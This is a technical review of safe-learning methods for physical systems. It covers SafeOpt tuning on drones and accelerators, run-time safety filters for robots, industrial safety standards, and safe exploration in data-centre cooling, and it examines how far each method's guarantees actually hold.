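The norm is defined using the Gaussian process's kernel k(x, x′), a formula for how strongly the results at two settings are related. With a common choice of kernel, k(x, x₁) is a smooth bump centred on x₁. The theorem concerns functions built by adding such bumps, f(x) = Σ αⱼ k(x, xⱼ), and the squared norm is Σᵢ Σⱼ αᵢ αⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ). A single bump of height 3 has norm 3 if k(x₁, x₁) = 1. A sharp spike needs many large bumps that nearly cancel, so its norm is very large. B therefore rules out such spikes between the tested settings. Wendl and colleagues assume the owner knows the same kind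 of number.

For the proof to hold, it is enough to set

β = 2B + 300 γₜ log³(t/δ)

where t counts the tests and γₜ measures how much t tests could reveal about f. Take B = 4, δ = 0.05 and a low value of 1 for γₜ. At the thirtieth test, √β is about 280, so the lower bound sits 280 standard deviations below the estimate. Suppose that the model of the fan starts with a standard deviation of 1 °C, the thermometer's noise is 0.1 °C and the true margin at speed 6 is 2 °C. The owner would have to repeat that first test more than 600 times before the safe set could grow at all. Nobody tunes a machine like this.

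Sui and colleagues also mention a way to do without L, which is to count a setting as safe if its own lower bound is above h. They write that this check is enough in practice. For example, if one noise-free test gives a margin of 2, the prior estimate is 0 and the prior standard deviation is 1, a neighbour with correlation 0.9 has an estimate of 1.8 and a standard deviation of 0.44. At two standard deviations its lower bound is about 0.9, so it joins the safe set. A setting with correlation 0.5 has a lower bound of −0.7 and stays out. Most later users adopted this version, in which safety depends entirely on the kernel and β.

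### Two numbers on a drone

In *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015) were the first to try the method on a real robot, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0 flying under motion-capture cameras. They tuned two gains in its position controller, which determine how strongly the drone responds to its distance from the target and to its speed. In each five-second test flight, the drone had to move one metre. They deliberately included some settings that would certainly cause a crash among the 10,000 possible combinations.

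In 30 flights the algorithm turned a sluggish controller into a fast, smooth one, and no flight fell below the performance threshold that defined safety. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation would have started with an unstable controller, because the model was least certain about it.

The team dropped L, which they regarded as one more number to tune, and set the bounds by hand at two standard deviations. If the model is correct, a setting at the edge of the safe set then has a 2.3% chance of being unsafe, and thirty independent tests there would produce at least one violation about half the time. Most tests lie well inside the edge, so the real risk was lower. However, a fixed multiplier limits only the risk of each test, whereas the theorem limits the risk of the whole series.

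Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig (2016), in *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints*, narrowed the gap between theory and practice. They proved that the version without L keeps its safety guarantee, though not its promise to explore everything reachable, and they used a much tighter formula for the multiplier:

√β = √B + 4σ √(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

Here σ describes the measurement noise. With σ = 0.1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the second term is 1.2. If the norm of f is at most 1, a multiplier of 2.2 is enough, so the hand-set value of 2 is only slightly too small. If the norm may be as large as 10, the multiplier must be 11.2. Whether 2 is close to enough therefore depends on B, the bound on the norm, which the team did not determine for the drone.

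The same paper also reports an instructive failure. The team switched to a different controller with two adjustable numbers and scored it by how closely the drone followed its target. They first defined safety as a minimum score, and the algorithm moved towards increasingly aggressive settings, which scored well but amplified measurement noise. The drone crashed badly, and they stopped the experiment. They then limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second. With this second constraint, the algorithm stayed within the limits and later tuned the drone to fly in a circle at up to 1.8 metres per second. Better constants would not have prevented the crash, because the original definition of safety covered only how closely the drone followed its target.

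These laboratory trials used the method without its guarantee. Berkenkamp and colleagues released their code, and others built on it, but neither paper describes a drone in regular service that tunes itself this way.

### Magnets at the Paul Scherrer Institute

The best-documented use on large equipment is at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland, which runs a high-intensity proton accelerator (HIPA) and an X-ray laser (SwissFEL). Operators at both machines spend hours adjusting magnets by hand because simulations are not accurate enough to find the best settings. At HIPA some protons always stray from the beam and make parts of the machine radioactive. If too many stray, an automatic interlock stops the beam, and restarting takes time.

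In *Tuning Particle Accelerators with Safety Constraints using Bayesian Optimization*, Kirschner, Mutný and colleagues (2022) used several algorithms to adjust the focusing magnets at HIPA. The goal was to reduce a weighted sum of about 60 loss readings while keeping 224 signals within their limits. They compared safe Bayesian optimisation with an unconstrained version and two standard search methods, Nelder–Mead and CMA-ES.

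| Beam current | Magnets tuned | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 µA | 5 | Nelder–Mead | Interlock at step 12 |
| 100 µA | 5 | Bayesian optimisation without constraints | Interlock at step 19 |
| 100 µA | 5 | CMA-ES | Exceeded a warning limit, no interlock |
| 100 µA | 5 | Safe variants | No interlock |
| About 1,930 µA (full production) | 16 | CMA-ES | Interlock, run stopped after 50 steps |
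| About 1,930 µA | 16 | Safe variant, one magnet at a time | Interlock, run stopped after 110 steps |
| About 1,930 µA | 16 | Safe variant, several magnets at once | Two complete runs, no interlock |

The successful variant matched or beat both CMA-ES and the loss level that human operators achieve. At full current the gain was modest because the machine was already close to its best settings. In another test, at SwissFEL, with loss monitors as the constraint, the team observed no losses. The paper gives the number of tuned settings in this test as 10 in one place and 24 in another. The two successful runs at full power are encouraging but too few to establish a low failure rate.

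Kirschner and colleagues set β to 1, which puts the bounds only one standard deviation from the estimate. Under the model, a setting at the edge of the safe set then has a 16% chance of a violation. To compensate, they used a signal's warning limit where it was below the interlock limit, and in the later configuration they added a 10% margin. The full-power runs had no such margin and merged all 224 signals into one, and the team suspects this caused the interlock in the one-magnet variant. Operators could also watch live plots of the predicted safe region and make the model more conservative if the predictions looked too optimistic. The plots let experts judge whether the assumptions looked reasonable, but nobody proved the assumptions. Kirschner and colleagues warn that no method can guarantee safety if a machine behaves in ways its model doesn't predict.

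By the adoption test, this is again a method used without its guarantee, but here it became a working tool. The Swiss Data Science Center's project page, *PACMAN HIPA*, describes the tuning software as deployed. *Automation of accelerator tuning with safety constraints using Bayesian Optimisation* (Snuverink, 2022) presents it as a control-room program in use at HIPA, SwissFEL and the PiE1 muon beamline, and notes that it still needs an operator. The example configuration again sets β to 1. At PiE1 the software adjusted 20 settings with no safety constraints, so it was working as an ordinary optimiser there. Snuverink planned more sessions for spring 2022, but neither source shows how much operators used the program after that.

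The institute could accept an unproved constant partly because the interlock protected the hardware even when the algorithm's predictions were wrong, so an error wasted only some beam time.

### Motion stages and spinal cords

Industrial motion systems offer similar conditions. They position a part or a tool very precisely, and their controllers have a few gains that technicians must set. *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* (2020) applies the idea to the axes of a grinding machine, in a mode in which the machine does no grinding, and presents the results as a numerical verification. *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023) reports physical tests in which SafeOpt tuned the gains of a Schneeberger positioning stage, and compares it with the manufacturer's existing solution, an automatic tuner built into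 the stage. *Adaptive Bayesian Optimization for High-Precision Motion Systems* (2024) used GoOSE, a related algorithm, to retune a stage of a type found in the semiconductor industry when its load or the length of its movements changed. These experiments bring the method close to commercial equipment, but they are not evidence that a manufacturer ships it.

Medicine was one of the original motives for this approach. Electrodes implanted along the spinal cord can activate the leg muscles of people with spinal injuries, but the wrong pattern of stimulation may be painful. In 2015, Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recordings of 351 stimulations in injured rats, so no animal received a pattern that the algorithm had chosen. In *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018), Sui, Zhuang and colleagues used a version that first expands the safe region and then looks for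 the best setting inside it. They applied it to people with tetraplegia, and physicians judged that it had covered the whole safe region after 300 to 400 tests.

*Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) describes a later clinical experiment that aimed to activate one muscle while leaving others alone. Therapists first gave a patient 132 standard stimulations to supply the model with data. Of the next 504, the algorithm chose 441 and the therapist chose the other 63. Each lasted 0.8 seconds. The team allowed only electrode patterns consistent with clinical experience, and therapists supervised every trial. As at the accelerator, people and fixed limits guarded against serious harm from the algorithm, so it is hard to say how much of the safety came from the confidence bounds.

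### Can anyone know the constants?

The central criticism, made by Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024) in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, is that SafeOpt needs an upper bound on the norm before the first test, but in realistic cases such a bound "appears to be impossible to derive from reasonable prior knowledge." Engineers can't find it by trial runs either, because the safety requirement already applies to those runs. If they guess too low, the algorithm may test unsafe settings, and if they guess very high to be careful, the confidence bounds become so wide that the safe set never grows. *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) concludes that an algorithm with a guessed B has no formal guarantee.

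This seems right, since the drone and accelerator studies both chose the multiplier by judgement. Researchers have responded in several ways.

Some methods estimate the norm from the data. The norm of the fitted curve is too low an estimate, because the curve leaves out any bumps that the data have not revealed. *PACSBO* (2024) replaces the guessed norm with one that the algorithm estimates as it runs. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) deliberately overestimates the norm and proves that its algorithm is safe with high probability. This is progress, but no finite set of tests can rule out a narrow spike between the tested settings, so any such proof must still assume something about the untested ones, including that the chosen kernel suits the function.

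The 2023 paper uses conformal prediction, which needs no norm. This method adjusts the width of the bounds according to the violations that occur and keeps the share of violations below a chosen level. An accelerator operator might accept an interlock in one test out of fifty, but a drone owner would be less willing to accept a crash at that rate.

Fiedler and colleagues prefer to drop B and keep L. Their algorithm, LoSBO, determines which settings are safe from the measurements, a bound on the noise and the slope limit, as in the fan example. It uses the Gaussian process only to choose which safe setting to test. *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control* (2025) recommends this approach to control engineers. An engineer may well find it easier to estimate how fast a temperature can change with fan speed than to estimate a norm in an abstract space of functions.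 But Berkenkamp and colleagues had removed L because they found it hard to choose. Which constant is easier to justify depends on the machine, and for many machines engineers may be unable to justify either.

### Why the method suits slow tuning

In all these cases, the algorithm adjusted a few settings between runs, while something else controlled the machine during each run. On the drone, SafeOpt chose two gains at most once every five seconds, and a conventional controller used them to steer about 70 times a second.

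SafeOpt's mathematics assumes that the result of each test depends only on the chosen setting. That is roughly true of a drone that returns to the same spot before every flight, but not of a controller that acts every minute, because a fan speed that is safe at 25 °C may be unsafe at 26.8 °C with the load rising. Adding current conditions as an input, as Berkenkamp and colleagues did with flying speed, helps when something outside the algorithm determines those conditions. When the algorithm's own actions change them, a guarantee needs a model of how the system moves from one state to the next. Google researchers took this approach in theoretical work on identifying a cooling system safely.

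The number of settings is another limit. If tests must lie a fifth of the range apart, covering two settings takes about 25 tests and covering sixteen takes about 150 billion. The institute's algorithm avoids this by searching along one line at a time, as *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) proposes, so it may stop at a good combination near the starting point and miss a better one farther away. Computation also limits the search, and Kirschner and colleagues put the practical limit at 1,000 to 2,000 data points. With a test every five seconds, 2,000 points last almost three hours, but a controller that acts 70 times a second would use them up in half a minute.

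Proton beams also drift, but the theorem assumes that f stays the same. Old tests gradually stop being evidence of which settings are safe, so the theorem applies better to a tuning session that lasts an hour than to a controller that learns for months.

In a trial of continuous learned control at the institute, the team protected the machine differently. *Development and Experimental Validation of a Machine Learning-Based Methodology* (Haj Tahar, Bocchio and colleagues, 2025), which Snuverink co-authored, describes twelve days of tests on HIPA's Injector 2. A reinforcement learner adjusted 14 variables while training at about 1% of the normal beam current, and an extra layer of software interlocks returned the machine to its last good setting after a fault. Bayesian optimisation was only a backup in case the learner failed to converge. Training set off 88 interlocks across five machine configurations,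 seven of them after the learner had converged. Haj Tahar (2026) reports that the learner later ran overnight without setting off any. SafeOpt is meant to keep every test within limits, but this team let the learner break them dozens of times at a beam power where doing so was harmless.

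## Filters that override a learned controller, and what robots use

At Injector 2, software outside the learner responded to each fault by returning the machine to its last good setting. Researchers have proved several families of theorems about this kind of arrangement. The theorems guarantee that, whatever the learned controller proposes, other components will replace every dangerous proposal in time.

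### Propose, check, replace

In the usual run-time filter, a monitor checks each proposal and a fallback controller takes over when necessary. Safety then rests on these two parts, so nobody has to verify the neural network. (Some cars run parallel safety software of this kind, and some fighter aircraft have automatic ground-collision avoidance.)

Krasowski and colleagues compare three ways a filter can prevent unsafe actions: replace an unsafe action with a safe one, move it to the nearest safe one, or remove unsafe options before the learner chooses. In their tests on a simulated pendulum and a simplified drone, all three prevented every violation. Replacement, one of the easiest to program, gave the best results on average, and reducing the learner's reward each time the filter stepped in improved learning further.

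The state of a robot driving straight at a wall is its distance d from the wall and its speed v. If its brakes give a constant deceleration a, it needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 1 m/s with braking of 2 m/s², that is 0.25 m. A filter must let the learner drive until d falls to this stopping distance, and then take over. The four best-known kinds of filter find this boundary in different ways.

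### Simplex and shields

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s to let engineers run unproven control software with a simple, well-understood controller as backup. *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) uses the same principle to let a four-legged robot learn while it walks. It defines a safe region for quantities such as body height and speed, and a smaller region inside it. The learner controls the robot inside the smaller region. When the robot reaches the edge of that region, the trusted controller takes over, steers it back inside and returns control to the learner.

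The gap between the two regions allows for delays in the sensors, computer and motors. If the robot approaching the wall takes 0.1 seconds to react, it travels another 0.1 m in that time, so the switch must happen at 0.35 m.

The proof also requires the trusted controller to succeed from every state in which it might take over. Mao and colleagues compute that controller from a simplified physical model, which they update at each takeover. They assume that the difference between the model and the real robot never exceeds a bound κ. If κ is too large for the chosen regions, the proof fails. They acknowledge that the assumption may not hold in unpredictable surroundings, and add a routine that estimates the difference during operation and tries to compensate for it.

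On a real robot, the learner needed 20 episodes of 15 seconds to walk safely without help, and the whole system coped with kicks, sudden pushes and a load of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back. In a simulated landscape with uneven ground and ice, the system finished a course in 45 seconds, compared with 56 for the trusted controller alone. Two older designs with fallback controllers failed on that course, one when the robot fell and the other when it hit an obstacle. A fallback controller therefore doesn't protect a robot in conditions the controller wasn't designed for.

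A shield finds the boundary by exhaustive search. Engineers divide the possible situations into a finite number of states, such as 5-centimetre steps of distance and 0.1 m/s steps of speed, and write down where each action could lead. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* treats the problem as a game against the environment:

1. Mark every state that already violates the specification, such as touching the wall while moving.
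2. Mark every state from which the environment can force the robot into a marked state, whatever the robot does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it marks nothing new.
4. During operation, allow only actions that cannot lead to a marked state.

If the model is right, this guarantee is absolute. It may also be too strict, because a shield designed for the worst possible wind might never let a drone take off. A probabilistic shield instead allows an action if the chance of a violation within a set number of steps can still stay below a threshold.

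This is weaker than it sounds, because at every step the shield assumes that the controller will act as safely as possible after the current action. Suppose the limit is a 10% chance of a violation over four steps, and a shortcut carries a 6% risk each time. The shield allows the shortcut every time, because one use followed by caution stays within the limit. But a controller that takes it four times in a row has a 22% chance of a violation.

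The search takes time proportional to the size of the model, but the model grows quickly as variables are added. Ten variables with 100 possible values each give 10²⁰ states, but the best current methods handle only billions. Engineers can leave out anything irrelevant to safety, which often makes the model much smaller. Researchers first used shields for learning controllers in computer games, and have only recently tried them on robots and cars.

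### Barrier functions and reachability

A control barrier function is a formula h that is positive when the system is safe and zero at the edge of the safe region. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The safety margin may shrink, but it must shrink more slowly as it gets smaller. If it starts at h(0), it is still at least h(0)·e^(−αt) after t seconds, so it never reaches zero.

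For the robot, let h be the distance to the wall. The distance shrinks at speed v, so the condition becomes v ≤ αh. With α = 2 per second, the robot may drive at up to 1 m/s when it is 0.5 m from the wall, and up to 0.2 m/s when it is 0.1 m away. At each moment the filter chooses the permitted action closest to the learner's proposal. For many machines, a computer can solve this small optimisation problem within milliseconds.

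The robot can follow the rule v = αh only if it can brake hard enough. It must slow down at a rate of αv, which is 2 m/s² when α is 2 and it enters the braking zone at 1 m/s. If an engineer sets α to 4, the robot must brake at 4 m/s², which is more than it can manage, and the inequality becomes impossible to satisfy. A valid h has to account for such limits. Krasowski and colleagues note that a valid h is hard to find, especially when obstacles move.

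Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, prove safety only for a small region around a resting point instead of writing down h for the whole system. For any other state, the filter simulates a backup policy for a few seconds and checks whether it reaches that region without a violation. They train the backup policy by reinforcement learning and need no separate proof for it, because the filter checks it in simulation each time. The method kept a drone with ten state variables within its limits during a looping manoeuvre, but the proof assumes the simulation matches the real dynamics exactly.

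Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes the largest possible safe region directly. For every state, it calculates how close the system will come to a violation if the controller always makes the best choice and any disturbance is as harmful as possible. For the robot at the wall, the safe region is exactly d ≥ v²/(2a).

The standard calculation fills in a grid of states, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 100 points per dimension, the robot's two dimensions need 10,000 points and six dimensions need a trillion. Krasowski and colleagues put the practical limit at about four dimensions, and others put it at six. A humanoid with 25 joints has 50 dimensions from the joints' angles and speeds alone. Researchers can train a neural network to approximate the answer for larger systems, but then they lose the proof.

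### If the brakes are weaker than the model

Suppose the robot can brake at only 1 m/s², perhaps because the floor is wet or the load is heavy. It then needs 0.5 m to stop from its full speed of 1 m/s. A filter that computed the boundary using 2 m/s² lets the robot drive at full speed until it is 0.25 m from the wall. The fallback then brakes as hard as it can, but the robot still hits the wall at 0.71 m/s. The proof is valid, but it assumes the robot can brake at 2 m/s², so it doesn't rule out this collision.

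To be careful, engineers can assume weaker brakes. If they assume a deceleration of 0.5 m/s², the filter starts to slow the robot one metre from the wall. In a crowded warehouse, the filter would intervene almost constantly, and the owner might switch it off.

A wrong measurement has the same effect as weak brakes. According to the survey of shields, a shield cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. All four methods rely on the measured state being correct, so if the vision system classifies a person as a shadow, the filter calculates the safe distance for a shadow.

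### What a perfect filter costs the learner

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a controller trained behind a perfect filter can earn as much reward in the long run as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place after training. A perfect filter replaces every unsafe action and leaves every safe action unchanged, so the controller can do nothing unsafe but can still learn any safe policy. Many researchers had believed that a filter inevitably limits how well a controller can learn to perform.

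A "perfect" filter must use the exact safe set, which is the largest set of states from which the system can avoid failure forever. An action counts as safe only if it keeps the system inside this set. If a robot can brake at 2 m/s², a filter that assumes 1 m/s² is safe but not perfect, because it slows the robot unnecessarily. The theorem also requires that the physics never change and that every training episode start inside the safe set.

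The requirement covers even very unlikely outcomes. If wind gusts follow a normal distribution, which has no upper limit, a drone near an obstacle may have no action that is safe in this sense. The requirement therefore suits disturbances with a known maximum, which somebody has to establish.

Oh and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated car with more than 40 observed quantities, too many to calculate the safe set exactly, so they trained a neural network to estimate it. This filter reduced violations but did not eliminate them. A second filter simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop, and allowed the action only if the car would come to rest safely. It had no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks, and the final policies performed at least as well as those trained without a filter.

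The experiment supports the claim that a good filter need not hurt performance. But it used a simulated car, whose motion can be predicted reliably and which is safe once it has stopped. Many real robots lack these advantages. A walking humanoid, for example, can't simply stop, because it has to keep balancing to stay upright.

### Training where falls are harmless

Few controllers with these proofs have run on physical hardware. Krasowski and colleagues found 47 studies of reinforcement learning with hard safety guarantees and listed physical experiments for only about half a dozen.

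Robot makers mostly avoid the problem of safe exploration by training in simulation. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged Spot, and ANYbotics, which makes the inspection robot ANYmal, have both described using reinforcement learning in simulation for walking. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Build a simulation of the robot and run many copies of it in parallel.
2. Give the copies different physical properties, such as friction, weight distribution and delays. This is called domain randomisation.
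3. Let the policy act, fall over and start again, while the learning algorithm improves it.
4. Freeze the policy and copy it to the real robot.

Dangerous exploration happens only in simulation. Randomising the simulated physics is also a practical way to handle the wrong braking figure. If some simulated robots brake at 1 m/s² and others at 2 m/s², a policy that can't distinguish them has to learn behaviour that works for both. But nothing guarantees that the real robot falls within the range, or that the simulation varies the right properties. Mao and colleagues trained a walking controller in simulation with random friction and delays, and found that it did not keep their real robot safe.

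A recent experiment on two robots shows that this practice is still far from the theorems. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a Unitree G1 humanoid to walk, squat and crawl, and a small Crazyflie drone to avoid moving obstacles. They trained every policy in simulation with random disturbances, then ran it on the real robot without further learning.

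Their method corrects each update of the policy so that the safety cost stays near its limit throughout training. The theorem bounds the cost with high probability if each update draws on enough simulated episodes. The required number N satisfies

N ≥ 2dB² ln(4d/δ)/ε²

where d is the number of parameters in the policy, B bounds the size of each gradient estimate, ε is the allowed error and δ is the chance of failure per update. (A similar condition for the cost itself is much easier to meet.) Take a small neural network with 100,000 parameters, B = 1 and ε = 0.1. To keep the total chance of failure at 5% over 1,000 updates, δ must be 0.00005. Each update would then need about 460 million episodes. At ten seconds per episode, that is more than 140 years of simulated walking for one update.

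Mestres and colleagues state that their experiments do not meet this condition or the one on step size. They also lack tight bounds on the errors that standard learning techniques introduce, and the guarantee depends directly on these errors. They wanted to limit the probability of any violation during an episode, but learning tended to stall, so they instead limited the average cost, which under suitable conditions also enforces the limit on probability.

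The method worked better than the theorem would suggest. The simulated humanoid broke its safety limits far less often than one trained by an ordinary algorithm without a constraint. At squatting, it was safer and performed better than one trained by constrained policy optimisation. An ordinary algorithm with a well-chosen penalty did about as well, but the right penalty varied from task to task and the team saw no clear way to choose it in advance, so the method's main practical gain was less tuning.

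The limits concerned the robot's posture. During walking, for example, the humanoid's base had to stay at least 0.67 m above the ground. Such a limit makes a fall less likely, but it does not protect someone who steps in front of the robot. The guarantee for training covers a simulated robot and does not extend to a real one whose physics differ from the simulation. By the adoption test, this is a laboratory trial of a method used without its guarantee.

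### What protects people

Safety around working robots depends mostly on measures that apply however the controller was made. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main international standard for industrial robots, covers emergency stops, speed monitoring, safe separation between people and machines, and limits on contact force when a robot works close to people.

*Guaranteed safety*, a product page from the industrial robot arm maker RobCo, describes a typical arrangement. A light barrier or another external sensor detects when an employee enters a zone. The robot slows down when the employee is in the outer zone, stops when they are in the inner one, and resumes work when they leave.

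More advanced systems continuously measure the distance between the person and the robot. The required separation is the distance the person could walk while the robot reacts and brakes, plus the distance the robot travels in that time, plus an allowance for measurement errors. Engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. If a robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², the person could cover 0.96 m and the robot 0.35 m, so they must stay at least 1.31 m apart before adding the allowance. If the robot brakes at 1 m/s², this rises to 2.36 m.

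This calculation depends on the braking figure, as the theorems do. But it involves only a few quantities, which engineers can measure on the machine, and an outside body can certify the equipment that enforces the result. Robotics 24/7's *Veo Robotics Obtains ISO Safety Certification for FreeMove* reports that the testing company TÜV Rheinland certified one such system under ISO 13849, a standard for safety-related control equipment. The system monitors the space around an industrial arm in three dimensions. The certificate applies to the monitoring system, and the arm may run any controller.

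Balancing robots don't fit this approach well. An emergency stop makes an ordinary robot arm safe by removing its power, but a humanoid without power may fall on the person the stop was meant to protect. An ISO working group has been drafting a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay upright.

Warehouse robots pose a different problem because the learned part is often the perception. *Runtime Safety Engineering for AI-Driven Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Negri, 2026) presents a proposal from Amazon Robotics. In its example, a neural network combines camera and laser data to detect people, while conventional software steers a robot that can travel at 2 m/s. The robot must always stay further from a person than its braking distance, and it must slow to 1 m/s within 2 m of a person and to 0.5 m/s within 1 m.

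Negri's analysis lists ways the robot could break these rules even when all its parts work. Another robot could pass and block the laser for 67 milliseconds just as someone steps out. A change in lighting could reduce the network's accuracy from 98.2% to 91.7% over three months. If fifty robots share a zone designed for twenty, the reaction time could rise from 22 to 180 milliseconds, which at full speed would add about 0.3 m to the stopping distance.

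The proposed remedy is a supervisor that monitors for unfamiliar inputs, failing sensors and delays, predicts what could happen, and slows or stops the robot. It closely resembles Simplex, but Negri derives it from a hazard analysis rather than from safe-learning theory, so it is weak evidence of that theory's influence. The supervisor has test targets instead of a theorem, including detecting at least 98% of hazards in 50,000 scenarios, which would permit 1,000 misses. In March 2026 it was still in development, and Amazon had not yet scheduled a 30-day pilot with ten robots.

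### Filters on commercial robots

Barrier functions have come closest to commercial use. *Safety-Critical Manipulation for Collision-Free Food Preparation* (Singletary, Guffey and colleagues, 2022) tested them on Flippy 2, a robot arm from Miso Robotics that moves baskets in and out of deep fryers. Miso employees co-wrote the paper, and the company helped fund it.

The arm repeats similar movements all day, but baskets shift and workers bump the equipment. The filter adjusts a stored movement so that the arm avoids 36 modelled objects. In 100 runs on the real robot, it always found a collision-free path. It took about 0.2 seconds per movement, compared with almost 6 seconds for a conventional planner that started from scratch.

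The theorem assumes that the arm's own motor controller corrects speed errors exponentially fast, at a rate λ greater than the filter's α. Singletary and colleagues consider this reasonable for industrial arms, but they report no measurement of λ. Another condition looks harder to meet. The nearest point on an obstacle can jump suddenly as the arm moves past a corner, so the proof adds a correction to the barrier condition:

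rate of change of distance ≥ −αh + 2w

Here w is an upper limit on the speed of any part of the arm. No part can move away from an obstacle faster than w, so the arm can satisfy the condition only where h is at least w/α. With w = 0.5 m/s and α = 5 per second, the arm would have to stay at least 10 cm from every obstacle. In the kitchen it often had less than a few centimetres of clearance, and the team writes that there was no room for a buffer. Their description of the software does not mention the correction. The hundred successful runs are good evidence that the filter works, but the proof probably doesn't cover them.

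Miso Robotics' *About Miso* lists White Castle and Jack in the Box among the restaurant chains that installed Flippy 2 between 2021 and 2023. The company then redesigned the robot as Flippy 3. Its timeline does not show that either version used the filter in restaurants. Flippy is also an imperfect example of safe learning, because the filter corrected planned movements rather than the output of a learned controller. In the test kitchen, a glass pane separated the arm from the workers.

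Andrew Singletary later co-founded 3Laws, which sells a barrier-function filter for mobile robots called Supervisor, in one free and two paid versions. SiliconANGLE (2024) describes it as software that oversees a robot's existing control system without changing it. The company says in Industrial Automation India's *AI powered robots optimise energy reduce idle time and waste* that its barrier functions and reachability analysis "mathematically enforce collision-avoidance without relying on heuristics."

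This is direct evidence that the theory has produced a commercial product, and its makers come from the research group that developed the method. A robot that runs Supervisor uses the method under the adoption test. The guarantee applies only if the robot's owner has also checked the braking, delays and sensor errors on that robot, which a general description of the product can't establish. Supervisor can also oversee conventional controllers or human operators, so we couldn't tell from sales alone how often it filters a learned controller.

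Large manufacturers are interested too. *CBFkit* (2024), a free programming toolkit from researchers at Toyota, makes barrier functions easier to design, and the team tried it on the company's Human Support Robot in a research demonstration. Amir Sharif, another founder of 3Laws, argues in *Rethinking robotic safety* that current standards date from a time of fixed arms, fences and worst-case assumptions, and no longer suit robots that learn and move among people. Sharif has a commercial interest in new rules, though the unfinished standard for balancing robots supports part of the argument. Until such filters count towards meeting the standards, a manufacturer that installs one will usually still need the certified stops and speed limits.

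## Cooling data centres and buildings

Safe-learning theory ought to suit cooling better than it suits robots. Temperatures change over minutes, so a controller has time to correct a mistake, and the operator can nearly always fall back on running the fans hard. Better control could also save money, since cooling takes 30 to 40% of the energy in a typical data centre. Google researchers published a method for exploring such a system safely in 2017 and reported exploring a live server floor in 2018. Three people worked on both projects.

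### A method written with Google's cooling in view

Lu, Zinkevich and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Exploration for Identifying Linear Systems via Robust Optimization*, start from the position of an engineer who knows almost nothing about how a cooling system responds. They assume that its state changes by a linear rule:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + noise

Here x is a list of temperatures and other readings, u is a list of settings such as fan speed and water flow, and the noise follows a normal distribution. The engineer doesn't know the matrices A and B, but does know one "nominal" action, such as very high fan speed and water flow, that keeps the air cold enough if repeated at every step. Repeating this action is expensive, and the engineer learns little from it about what other actions do.

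The method widens the range of permitted actions as it learns:

1. Take varied actions from the region currently thought safe and record what happens.
2. Estimate A and B from the records, and compute a radius ε such that the true matrices lie within ε of the estimates with 95% confidence.
3. Find the largest distance δ such that any sequence of 20 actions within δ of the nominal action keeps the temperature below its limit, for every pair of matrices inside the confidence ball.
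4. Explore inside the new region and go back to step 2.

SafeOpt also grows a region outward from a known safe setting, but it treats each test as a separate trial. Lu and colleagues check whole sequences of actions because a step that is safe in itself can make a later violation unavoidable. In one of their examples, a reading must stay below 1. The first action lowers it from 0.5 to 0.25 but raises a second reading to 1. At the next step, the second reading feeds into the first, which reaches 1.125 whatever the controller does.

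The speed of the whole process depends on how fast the confidence ball shrinks. Its radius is

ε = σ √(d·q / (n·λ))

where σ is the size of the noise, d is the number of readings, n is the number of recorded steps and q is a constant set by the confidence level. The last quantity, λ, measures how much the data vary in the direction that the learner has explored least.

Lu and colleagues tested the method on a simplified model of one fan coil, a unit that blows air over water-cooled pipes, which they derived from a Google data centre. The model has five readings and two controls, and each step lasts 30 seconds. If the error in the matrices could exceed 2.15% of their overall size, the safe region shrank to the nominal action alone. With the experiment's settings, getting below that level requires n·λ to reach about 5. If λ were 0.1, some 50 steps would be enough. But a learner confined to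 a small region produces data that hardly vary, which lowers λ and slows learning. The errors they report for exploration within a single region imply a λ of about 0.0005, so the learner would need roughly 10,000 steps, or 85 hours.

Exploring from up to 14 overlapping regions lowered the bound on the error after 20,000 steps to 0.0224, compared with 0.0305 for a single region. The actual error was about a fifth of the bound. Those 20,000 steps would take 166 hours on one fan coil, but the team points out that a data centre has many fan coils and could explore on all of them at once.

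The guarantee is weaker than the four steps suggest. It covers only the expected temperature, and a room whose expected temperature is exactly at the limit will be above it about half the time. Lu and colleagues also define a version that holds with high probability, but they tested only the weaker one. For step 3, they derived a formula that bounds the worst case, found it too loose to be useful, and replaced it with a numerical search for the matrices and actions that would do the most harm. That search can miss a violation, so even in simulation the running code did not fully provide the guarantee. The method also starts from a small region around the nominal action that somebody must already know to be safe.

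### Correcting one action at a time

DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company, produced a second method with cooling in mind. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, place a run-time filter directly after the learned policy. They train a neural network on recorded data to predict how an action a changes a temperature over the next step:

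next temperature ≈ present temperature + g·a

The network works out g from the present state. The filter then picks the action closest to the learner's proposal that keeps the predicted temperature at or below a limit C. If only one limit is at stake, the answer takes a few lines of code:

corrected action = a − k·g, where k = max(0, (present temperature + g·a − C) / (g·g))

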